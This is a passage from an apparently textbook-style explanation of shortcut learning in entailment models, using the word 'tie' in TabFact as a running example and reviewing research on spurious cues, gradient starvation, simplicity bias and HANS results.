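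A statement-only baseline cannot detect cues that depend on both the statement and the evidence. In SNLI, 8.8% of the true statements consist entirely of words from the caption, compared with only 0.2% of the others, so about 96% of the statements with this property are true. Tables can provide similar cues. An editor who falsifies "Greg Norman earned 1,654,959" might type 1,700,000, a number that appears nowhere in the golf table. A model could learn to refute any statement whose number is missing from the table. It would then wrongly accept "Greg Norman earned 1,543,192", because that number appears in Mayfair's row.

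### Whether the correlation is spurious

If "tie" does turn out to predict "refuted", it isn't obvious that anything is wrong with the data. The strictest position is that of Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*: in a task that is meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They use film reviews as an example. "Amazing" mostly occurs in favourable reviews, but anyone who knows English can also understand it under negation or in sarcasm, so the word alone should not decide. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels this means

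p(label | word) = 0.5 for every word

By this standard half of all "tie" statements should be true, however rare real ties may be.

Gardner and colleagues model the writers' bias as rejection. In their model, writers draw examples from a balanced supply, but when an example contains "tie" and is labeled "entailed", they discard it with probability r and draw again. Among the remaining "tie" examples, the share that are not entailed is 1/(2 − r). For this share to reach 80%, r has to be 0.75, which means writers discard three out of four entailed "tie" examples. Collecting more data in the same way would only bring the measured share closer to 80%.

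They also propose a test for whether an imbalance is more than chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share of one label among the n uses of a word, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 0.5 in TabFact. If 120 of a word's 200 uses are in refuted statements, p̂ is 0.6 and z is 0.1/0.0354, or about 2.8. For one word chosen in advance, this would be good evidence of bias, since chance alone gives a z at least that high about once in 430 tries. But in a vocabulary of 28,000 words, the size of SNLI's, about 65 words would reach that z by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold that allows for the number of words tested. This threshold is a z of about 5, which a word with a 60% share reaches only after about 615 uses.

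In the invented example, 738 of the 923 uses of "tie" in the training set are labeled false, which gives a z of about 18. The test would immediately flag "tie", which the statement-only baseline cannot detect. However, the test treats every use as an independent draw, and a single worker who favors the word could produce many of them.

Ranking by z also ranks highly some frequent words with a modest skew that ranking by PMI misses, such as "there" and "near" for entailment in SNLI. Such words still affect trained models. Gardner and colleagues tested a network trained on SNLI by giving it one word at a time as its entire input. The average probability it assigned to entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for entailment than for the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural. A model may treat the same words differently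 in a full sentence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this definition groups together two different kinds of correlation. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may be correlated with favourable reviews. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review favourable, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. "Amazing" predicts the label because of what it means, whereas "pizza" predicts it only because these reviewers happen to like pizza, so that correlation will fail with reviewers who don't.

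Eisenstein used a small artificial grammar to show that whether a word predicts the label does not determine whether changing the word changes the label. For example, "pizza" can predict the label although changing it never changes the label. And if exactly half of all sentences contain a negation, regardless of sentiment, then neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label alone, although changing either one reverses it. Real language is almost never so perfectly balanced, so nearly every word will correlate with some label. Deciding which correlations are dangerous requires knowledge of the task that a statistical test cannot provide.

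"Tie" is like "amazing", so on Eisenstein's account its correlation with the label isn't a classic spurious one. The 80% could still easily change in another domain, because it depends on the share of true ties, which is a frequency. Eisenstein argues that word meanings are fairly stable across domains but frequencies are not.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accepted the strict definition for the sake of argument and pointed out that if single words can mislead a model, so can pairs of words. In their example training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and learn nothing about negation. In the golf table, "tie in rank" is always false and "tie in wins" is sometimes true, so balancing "tie" alone would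 leave the longer phrases as cues. Pairs can be balanced too, then triples, and so on, but once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the data contains nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky don't know whether there is a useful level of balancing between these extremes.

Removing the offending examples has a similar problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in true and neutral statements, where it becomes a new artifact.

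### Why deleting the word is no cure

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make Eisenstein's distinction more exact with two probabilities from the study of causation. For a word and a label y:

- probability of necessity = p( replacing the word changes the label | the word is present and the label is y )
- probability of sufficiency = p( putting the word in makes the label y | the word is absent and the label is not y )

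The name of a director in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. Negation in an entailment pair scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs to see the "not" to judge the statement but can't judge it from the "not" alone.

The word "tie" behaves like negation. The false statement "Greg Norman and Billy Mayfair tie in rank" becomes true when "differ" replaces "tie", so "tie" was necessary for the statement to be false. It is not sufficient, because the true statement "Greg Norman and Lee Janzen are level in wins" stays true when "tie" replaces "are level". The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency depend on which replacements are allowed, because any true statement with "differ" becomes false when "tie" replaces it. Deleting "tie" from the original sentence leaves "Greg Norman and Billy Mayfair in rank", which makes no claim that could be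 true or false.

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing a feature of each kind from a model. For the irrelevant kind, they added "!!" to some statements in MultiNLI, mostly ones labeled neutral. For the necessary kind, they used the overlap in words between statement and evidence. They fine-tuned a network on data in which neither feature predicted the label, then repeatedly altered its internal vectors until a simple classifier could no longer detect the feature in them. Removing "!!" did not significantly change accuracy. Removing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the examples they measured, in which overlap points to the wrong label. The network needed to combine overlap with other information, so removing overlap made that information useless too.

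### If real ties are rare

The model has arguably learned something true. Of the 50 possible "tie" statements about the golf table, 41 are false, so someone who had to guess the label of one without seeing the table should guess "refuted". Schwartz and Stanovsky defend such defaults in general. They argue that people rely on defaults all the time, because most of what a text conveys is left unsaid, and that a model without them would be worse at understanding language.

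The defence is partly right, but it assumes that the dataset reflects how often real ties occur. TabFact's writers started by writing a true statement rather than picking pairs of players at random. About half of the dataset's statements are true, whereas random claims about a table would not be true half the time. The writers therefore determined what share of TabFact's "tie" statements is false. How often ties occur also varies greatly between columns, even within one small table, where none of the ten pairs of players tie in rank but four tie in wins.

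Defaults are also meant for cases where information is missing, and even then Schwartz and Stanovsky would often prefer that a model abstain or ask. In table entailment, the input contains the necessary context, and the model has to compare two cells.

A prior does no harm if the model also checks the table. Odds of 41 to 9 against a tie contribute −1.5 to the log-odds that the statement is true, which the sigmoid turns into a probability. If the model compares the cells, finds them equal and adds 6 for that (an invented figure), the total is 4.5 and the probability of entailment is 0.99. If it never compares them, the total stays at −1.5, and the model gives "Greg Norman and Lee Janzen tie in wins" a probability of 0.18, although both have 3 wins.

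## Why training finds the word before the comparison

Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest from the current weights. Using a single informative word can lower the loss almost at once, while comparing two cells has several parts and helps only when they work together. A model that combines a prior with a check of the table still has a lower loss than one that uses the prior alone, so training ought to favour the check eventually.

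### What the comparison takes

To judge "Greg Norman and Billy Mayfair tie in rank" from the table, a model has to do five things:

1. Find the rows for the two players.
2. Find the column that "rank" refers to.
3. Read the value where each row meets that column.
4. Test whether the two values are equal.
5. Turn the result into a verdict. "Tie" claims equality, so unequal values refute the statement.

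Detecting the cue requires only one token. "Tie" has the same embedding in every statement, and one layer of attention can carry it to the start marker, which the model uses to compute its verdict.

Finding the right cell is hard even for general language models. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find a row by its value in one column and return its value in another. The models' wrong answers tended to come from the right row but the wrong column when the text listed the table row by row, and from the right column but the wrong row when it listed the table column by column. On tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, the models were 42 to 54 points more accurate with the row-by-row format. TAPAS also receives its table row by row, but its column embeddings mark which column each token belongs to.

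The lookup also takes up much of a network's depth. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied 16 models on TabFact and three other datasets. They report that early layers spread their attention across the table, middle layers concentrate it on the relevant cells, and late layers amplify those cells' contribution. Blocking attention to the table in either the first or the second quarter of the layers lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. In a test of 200 simple lookups, the middle layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed to focus on the correct cell in 52.8% of the model's errors.

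### A model with two inputs

A small invented example shows what this difference does to training. Suppose every statement in a dataset claims either that two players tie or that they differ. Of the "tie" statements 80% are false, and of the "differ" statements 80% are true. The model receives only two numbers for each statement:

x₁ = −1 for "tie", +1 for "differ"

x₂ = +0.1 if the cells support the statement, −0.1 if they don't

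The cue, x₁, points to the correct label 80% of the time. The comparison, x₂, always does, but its small size stands for a network that represents the result of the comparison only faintly. The model is a logistic regression with the same sigmoid and loss as before:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The derivative of the loss with respect to z is still p − y (the predicted probability minus the label), so the gradients for the two weights are

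∂loss/∂w₁ = (p − y) · x₁

∂loss/∂w₂ = (p − y) · x₂

The gradients for both weights contain the same residual, p − y. If the model already gives a statement nearly the right probability, the residual is close to zero and neither weight changes much, regardless of which input produced the right answer.

Training starts with both weights at zero, where p is 0.5 for every statement. Four fifths of the statements push w₁ up and one fifth push it down, for an average push of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. Every statement pushes w₂ up, but only by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. w₁, the cue's weight, therefore grows six times as fast as w₂ at first. Because x₂ is also a tenth the size of x₁, the cue's contribution to z grows sixty times as fast as that of x₂.

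If w₂ stayed at zero, w₁ would settle at log 4, or 1.39, which gives the cue's verdict a probability of 0.8. The residual would then be 0.2 (ignoring its sign) on statements that follow the cue and 0.8 on the exceptions. The average push on w₂ would be

0.1 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.032

Fitting the cue has reduced the training signal for learning the comparison by about a third. Half of the remaining signal comes from examples where the cue predicts the wrong label, although they make up only a fifth of the data.

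The table follows both weights under gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1 and the whole dataset used at each step.

| Step | Cue's contribution to z (w₁) | Comparison's contribution (0.1 · w₂) | Average push on w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.04 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 0.029 |
| about 375 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.020 |
| much later | approaches 0.69 | keeps growing | approaches 0 |

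For about the first 375 steps, the model is right on every statement that follows the cue and wrong on every exception, so its accuracy is 80%. Then the comparison with the table begins to contribute more than the cue, and accuracy rises to 100%. The cue's weight never returns to zero, but the remaining bias is harmless because the comparison outweighs it.

The comparison is easier to learn in this example than in a real network, because x₂ exists from the start. A real network has to learn to compute x₂, and the gradient that reaches the layers responsible for it is (p − y) · w₂. While w₂ is small, those layers get very little signal, however large the residual p − y is.

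### When the comparison catches up

A fainter comparison takes much longer to overtake the cue. At a strength of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it takes about 38,000 steps, while at 0.8 it is ahead from the first step. A more reliable cue also delays the comparison, which takes about 2,400 steps if the cue is right 95% of the time. A developer who stops training before the comparison overtakes the cue gets a model that follows the word.

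Some conditions make the delay permanent. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, such as (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), and a model needs a large weight to rely on a faint input. In this example, the comparison never catches up with the word if λ is above about 0.002. It also never catches up if the cue has no exceptions in the training data, because every statement then pushes both weights up and w₂ stays at exactly a tenth of w₁. The comparison then contributes a hundredth as much to the verdict as the word does.

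Researchers call the shrinking push "gradient starvation". The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this effect for neural networks in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Their theorem covers a task with two labels, trained with cross-entropy and a weight penalty, in which two features of unequal strength are slightly entangled. It also assumes a network so wide that its output stays a linear function of its weights throughout training (the "neural tangent kernel" regime). Under these conditions, the trained network responds less to the weaker feature when the stronger one is made even stronger.

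They also show the effect in a small ordinary network. The network learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this. However, the straight line resembles a cue without exceptions, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a cue that is wrong one time in five.

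Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied almost the same set-up as the two-input example but got a different result. Their linear model also received a cue ten times as large as the perfectly reliable feature, and the cue was right 90% of the time. They added 298 inputs of pure noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On new data in which the cue was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, and even 50,000 passes through the training data didn't raise it above chance.

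The noise let the model fit the training data without needing the reliable feature. About 100 training examples contradicted the cue, but each had its own string of 298 random numbers that identified it. The model used the cue for the majority and memorised the exceptions by their random numbers.

Puli and colleagues trace this to the loss. Once a model gets every training example right, cross-entropy still falls as the margins grow (the margin is z, with its sign flipped for examples labelled 0). Gradient descent on a linear model then moves towards the solution whose smallest margin is as large as possible for the size of its weights. A large cue plus some memorisation can reach a given margin with smaller weights than a faint but reliable feature. Their proof requires enough training examples, exceptions in fewer than a tenth of them, many noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions,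 and a sufficiently large cue. With no noise inputs and at least some exceptions, maximising the margin favours the comparison, which is why the model in the two-input example ends up relying on it.

In table entailment, a word's association with the label adds nothing once a model has compared the right cells. Puli and colleagues show that a model can still prefer such a cue. Their result matters here because it does not rely on the common explanation that models learn shortcuts to improve predictions on the training data. It does not establish whether entailment models memorise exceptions in this way, but they could, since names and numbers make most statements easy to tell apart.

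### Simple features and available ones

Real networks are nonlinear, and so is a test for equality. The statement that Norman and Mayfair tie is true if the difference between their ranks is 0 and false if it is positive or negative. No single threshold on that difference separates true from false, whereas one threshold is enough to detect the word "tie".

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define simplicity this way, by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. Their theorem compares two features that each predict the label perfectly. One needs a single threshold. The other is a "3-slab" feature, which has one class in the middle and the other on both sides, like the test for equality. They prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent, relies almost entirely on the one-threshold feature. The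 proof assumes that the output weights are fixed, all other inputs are noise, and training uses hinge loss (which, unlike cross-entropy, is exactly zero for examples classified with enough margin).

The theorem doesn't cover a cue that is sometimes wrong, but Shah and colleagues tested one. Each example in their data had one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and 49 complex features that each predicted it every time. Six small networks trained on this data scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. When the simple feature was scrambled, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the other 49. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was missing, which shows that they could learn the complex ones. The features are artificial, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point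 out that this line of work has relied on semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature".

A feature may be easy to use for reasons other than simplicity. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, 2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They varied the two independently in artificial data. The core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut less often, but they made the shortcut up to 64 times as large. They measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier would. When the shortcut was large enough, networks preferred it despite its lower reliability, and deeper networks had a stronger preference for it.

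Linear models showed little of this bias, whereas a single nonlinear hidden layer produced it. Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, using approximations that hold when the data varies little around each class's average. Puli and colleagues' linear model did fail badly, probably because their data was different. No rule classifies Hermann and colleagues' data perfectly, so a linear model's loss has a single lowest point, and enlarging an input doesn't change the predictions there. Many rules classify Puli and colleagues' data perfectly, and the size of each input influences which of them training finds.

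Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside such experiments. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the true label. A word's 95% reliability may therefore help it compete with the comparison both by making it more predictive and by making it more available.

### Extractability in language models

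In a model already trained on general text, a feature's availability depends on how that training shaped the model's internal vectors. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, call this availability "extractability" and measure it by description length. A model learns to detect a feature from growing portions of a dataset, and at each stage it predicts the labels of the next portion. The description length is the total number of bits needed to correct these predictions, so it is short for a feature the model learns quickly.

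One of their experiments comes close to "tie" against equality. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence, and the correct rule was that the first number equals the last. For a small recurrent network, the cue cost 0.37 kilobits and the equality rule 397.64, about a thousand times as much. (Writing out the 200,000 labels with no model at all would cost only 200 kilobits. The equality rule cost more because the network overfitted the early portions and made confident mistakes on the next ones.)

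They then trained the network on data in which the cue and the correct rule usually occurred together, and varied the share of examples that contradicted the cue by containing it when the rule didn't hold. When the correct rule was the presence of the number 1, which is as simple as the cue, the network stopped making mistakes once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the cue. With the equality rule, the network kept following the cue even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

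Across 20 artificial grammar tasks, pre-trained models such as BERT and T5 also needed fewer counterexamples the easier the correct feature was to extract relative to the cue. Lovering and colleagues caution that this is a correlation and that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models trained with rewards.

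Models don't always learn a cue word first. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions for which several shortcuts all gave the right answer, then tested them on questions for which only one did. In the multiple-choice datasets, one shortcut was to pick the option containing a particular word ("and" in RACE, a collection of English exams), and the other was to pick the option that shared the most words with the passage and question.

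The models relied more on shared words early in training and more on the single word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that attention can detect matching words from the start, whereas a model needs hundreds of steps to learn which word predicts the label in a given dataset. Description length correctly predicted the final preference but not the early one. For BERT on RACE, it was 0.52 kilobits for the single word and 4.16 for word overlap. An entailment model may likewise begin by matching names and numbers between statement and table, and learn to rely on the word "tie" later.

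They also varied the share of training examples that contradicted each shortcut. BERT did equally well on examples that fitted the shortcut and examples that contradicted it when the contradicting share was 80% for the single word and 90% for word overlap. The single word, which was easier to learn, therefore needed fewer counterexamples. This seems to conflict with what Lovering and colleagues found, but the two studies measure different things. Equal scores on both groups don't mean low error on either, and examples that contradict a shortcut may be harder for other reasons. For "tie", the number experiment is the better guide because it includes an explicit test for equality and measures the errors that the cue causes.

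### Shortcut words inside trained models

These experiments infer a model's rule from its answers, but researchers can also trace a cue through the network. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name in some positive film reviews and another's in some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. The model correctly classified 84.1% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54.3% when the name associated with negative reviews replaced them.

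When each name occurred in only 0.1% of the reviews (about 25) and went with its usual label 80% of the time, accuracy still fell by 4 points on reviews where a name appeared with a different label. A cue that is quite rare and as imperfect as the hypothetical "tie" can therefore still change a model's predictions.

To find where this happened, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on the same review with a neutral name and copied selected internal values from one run into the other. If copying a component's values changes the verdict, that component carries the effect. The first layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, added information about the name. Attention heads are parallel units that move information between tokens, and a few of them in the last layers moved this information to the final token, where it pushed the model directly towards a label. The researchers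 describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole review.

The traced route explains only part of the lost accuracy. Copying it alone into a run with a neutral name reproduced 11 of the 19.5 points. Switching off the late heads cut the average loss from 30 points to 6 and barely changed accuracy on reviews with their original names. Doing the same for "tie" would be riskier, because a model that compares cells also has to read that word.

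A model can also contain the right operation and still give the shortcut's answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which some models completed with "bird". The models chose the right answer over the wrong one for only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts. But adding the negation made the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one in at least 95% of cases, so some part of the network was processing it.

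When Zhou and colleagues stopped the late attention layers from bringing in information from earlier words, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%. They conclude that late heads promote words associated with the main concept ("fly" with "bird") and that this outweighs the correct computation. They chose the cut-off layer that worked best for each model on the same prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. These shortcuts also came from general training on text, not from correct-or-incorrect labels. Still, a model that gives a wrong verdict on a "tie" statement might have compared the cells but given the result too little weight.

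### How rank embeddings help

In the two-input example, doubling the strength of the comparison cuts the wait to about a quarter. The numeric-rank embeddings in TAPAS can be seen as an attempt to strengthen the comparison. They let a model compare the earnings of Norman and Mayfair by their ranks, 5 and 4, instead of having to learn how the order of digits determines the size of a number.

If equal values get equal ranks, the model only has to detect whether two ranks are the same to check a claim about a tie. Each rank has the same embedding in every numeric column of every table, so a test learned on earnings can carry over to wins. The benefit is smaller for the sentence about Norman and Mayfair, because "1" and "2" are already short, distinct tokens. The model still has to find the two rows and choose the column without help from these embeddings.

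Herzig and colleagues trained TAPAS without each kind of embedding in turn to measure how much it contributed. They used three question-answering datasets, not entailment data, and shortened the pre-training. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Removed from TAPAS | SQA | WikiSQL | WikiTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric ranks | −4.6 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| Rows and columns | −19.4 | −10.6 | −11.6 |
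| Pre-training on tables | −12.5 | −3.9 | −11.1 |

Ranks clearly helped on only one dataset. On WikiTQ, the model did slightly better without them, although many of the dataset's questions involve comparisons. Locating cells mattered far more than ordering their values. The last row of the table covers what the model learned in pre-training, when it filled in hidden words and cells in millions of Wikipedia tables before seeing any labels for the task.

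## Few labels, many labels and prior knowledge

Experiments on text entailment show that training on more labels can increase a model's reliance on a shortcut, such as a word like "tie". The model may start out fairly free of the shortcut, thanks to its general training on text, and then learn it from the labels.

### From no labels to 512 per class

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested this with RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT that has 355 million weights and was trained on more text. Because RoBERTa is trained to fill in missing words, they could give it the evidence, a question mark, a blank and then the statement, and check whether it rated "yes" (entailed), "maybe" (neutral) or "no" (contradicted) most likely in the blank. This produces a verdict before the model is trained on any entailment labels. They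 then fine-tuned the model on random samples of MultiNLI with between 16 and 512 examples per label, using five samples of each size, and reported medians.

They also tested the models on HANS, a challenge set (a test set built so that a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers). Every HANS statement reuses words from its evidence, but only half follow from it. A model that answers "entailed" whenever the words overlap therefore scores 50%.

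| Training | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| 512 examples per label | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| The same, with weights held near their starting values | 82.7% | 60.2% |
| The same, with the first 18 of 24 layers frozen | 76.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, with the first 12 layers frozen | 83.5% | 54.3% |

The average accuracy on HANS hides how biased the predictions became toward entailment. On the subset where the statement reuses the premise's words in a different order, accuracy fell below 10% for statements that don't follow and reached 100% for those that do. Such a model labels "the cat chased the mouse" as entailing "the mouse chased the cat". Training on SNLI had a similar effect. Accuracy on pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and the same sentence with the two people swapped fell from 64.7% to 50.1%.

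Without fine-tuning, the model got only about half of the MultiNLI examples right and scored 62.6% on HANS, which is not far above chance. It learned a lot about the task from the labels, but it also learned to rely on word overlap.

Very few labels can be enough for that. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned the same model on 16 MultiNLI examples per label. It scored 98.7% on the HANS statements that fit the overlap rule and 7.4% on the others. Cues in the wording alone took more examples to learn. On COPA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, training on up to 32 examples gave about the same accuracy on questions with and without such cues. After 100 examples, accuracy was 84.6% on questions with cues and 80.0% on questions without. This fits Shinoda and colleagues' finding that models use matching words early and learn later which single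 word predicts the label. For a cue like "tie", more labels may therefore make a model rely on the cue more at first.

### Holding the weights near their starting values

Utama and colleagues treated the problem as forgetting: fine-tuning overwrites something useful that the model already knew. Their remedy is a penalty on moving the weights:

loss = α · L + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L is the usual cross-entropy, θᵢ is a weight, and θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning. λ is 5,000, so a single weight that moves by 0.01 adds 0.25 to the penalty before the factor (1 − α) reduces it. α rises along an S-shaped curve and passes 0.5 after 60% of the training steps, so the main influence on training shifts from the penalty to the labels.

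This penalty pulls the weights towards their pre-trained values, rather than towards zero as an ordinary weight penalty does in the two-input example. It recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 1.6 points. Freezing 18 layers did slightly better on HANS but lowered MultiNLI accuracy far more, and freezing 12 layers did not help on HANS.

The penalty can only preserve knowledge the model already has from pre-training. BERT-base scored just 55.9% on HANS before fine-tuning, so it had little to preserve. The same limit would apply to tables, because keeping a model's weights close to their pre-trained values won't teach it to find two cells and compare them if it can't already.

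### What counterexamples add

More labels from the same source don't change the share of exceptions to a cue, and in MultiNLI that share is tiny. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 examples, out of about 393,000, in which every word of the statement occurs in the evidence but the statement does not follow. That is about one in 540. A random sample of 1,536 examples, the most that Utama and colleagues used, would contain about three, and a sample of 48 would usually contain none.

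Tu and colleagues showed that these few examples matter. They removed non-entailed training examples, starting with those with the highest word overlap, and compared this with removing equally many examples at random. Removing the high-overlap examples steadily lowered accuracy on HANS, while random removal left it unchanged. Once 6.4% of the training data had been removed in order of overlap, most pre-trained models were near chance. They concluded that pre-training helps a model learn from a small minority of examples, but doesn't let it work out a pattern it has never seen.

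Harder rules need more counterexamples, as in Lovering and colleagues' experiments. Tu and colleagues also studied pairs of questions that people had marked as duplicates or not. The shortcut in this task is to call two questions duplicates if they contain the same words, and the training data has 247 exceptions. Pre-trained models still did badly on a challenge set called PAWS, which has pairs like "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". When trained directly on challenge examples, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples.

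Labels from related tasks can help a model use the exceptions in its training data. Adding entailment data to the question pairs raised BERT-base's score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. With the entailment data but without the exceptions in the question pairs, the score was only 38.2%.

Pre-training also affects which rule a model picks when two fit the labels equally well. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 artificial tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label perfectly. One surface feature was whether the sentence contained the word "the". They pre-trained versions of RoBERTa from scratch on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They also replaced up to 1% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that contradicted the surface rule.

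| Words in pre-training | Share of counterexamples at which models switched to the grammatical rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if ever |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often none needed |

Even the models with less pre-training could usually learn the grammatical feature when it was the only one that predicted the label, but a preference for that feature took much more text to acquire. The public RoBERTa usually ignored "the" even when the word predicted every label. This gives some hope that a model would also ignore "tie", though "tie" is central to what a sentence claims, while "the" adds almost nothing to it.

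In the invented TabFact example, 185 of the 923 "tie" statements are true. These 185 make up 0.2% of the training set, about the same share as the exceptions in MultiNLI. Lovering and colleagues' number experiment suggests that this may be too few for a model to learn the correct rule when that rule is a test for equality.

Developers can also add too many examples that contradict a familiar association. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on mixtures of these examples and ordinary ones. A larger share of contradicting examples improved accuracy on new kinds of misleading cases but lowered it on ordinary cases.

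### Larger models and longer training

Other results seem to contradict those of Utama and colleagues. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned models on all of MultiNLI and tested them on the word-overlap part of HANS after one and six passes through the training data. The figures are medians of six runs.

| Model | Passes | Statements that fit the overlap rule | Statements that contradict it |
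|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% |

Bandel and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut by the gap between the last two columns. For BERT-base, this gap fell from 93.7 points to 18.5. But the model's average over the two groups only rose from about 50% to 53%, so it had mostly stopped predicting "entailed" without learning to tell the cases apart. The RoBERTa models did learn the distinction. These changes barely showed in ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI, where six passes added at most 1.5 points.

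Tu and colleagues saw the same delay. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. As in the two-input example, a developer who ended training when MultiNLI accuracy levelled off would get the worse model.

Utama and colleagues also tried longer training. With 512 examples per label, accuracy on the HANS statements that don't follow dropped at once and stayed low through nine passes. The results probably differ because their largest samples contained only about three counterexamples, against 727 in the full dataset. A model can memorise three exceptions, so repeating them can't help much. For RoBERTa-large, accuracy on HANS was 62.6% with no labels, 54.8% with 1,536, and 77.1% when Tu and colleagues used the full dataset. These experiments differed in how they fine-tuned the model, so the three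 numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that accuracy first falls and then recovers as the number of labels grows.

Counterexamples do not fully explain why some models avoid the shortcut. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, fine-tuned Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, on at most 128 examples. A sample that small would rarely contain even one MultiNLI counterexample. As the number of examples grew, the smallest models still did poorly on HANS, much as Utama and colleagues had found, but the larger ones improved. The larger models' preference for the right rule must have come mainly from pre-training. Results varied widely between runs, and Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 HANS examples were enough to tell which fine-tuned versions of a 13-billion-weight model did well.

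Newer tests show that making a model larger does not by itself prevent shortcut learning. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MultiNLI examples. Both models scored above 90% on MultiNLI, but on the HANS examples where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, they scored only 39.2% and 45.1% respectively. On HANS as a whole, Llama scored 69.6%, while RoBERTa-large, which is less than a twentieth of its size but was trained on all of MultiNLI, scored 77.1%.

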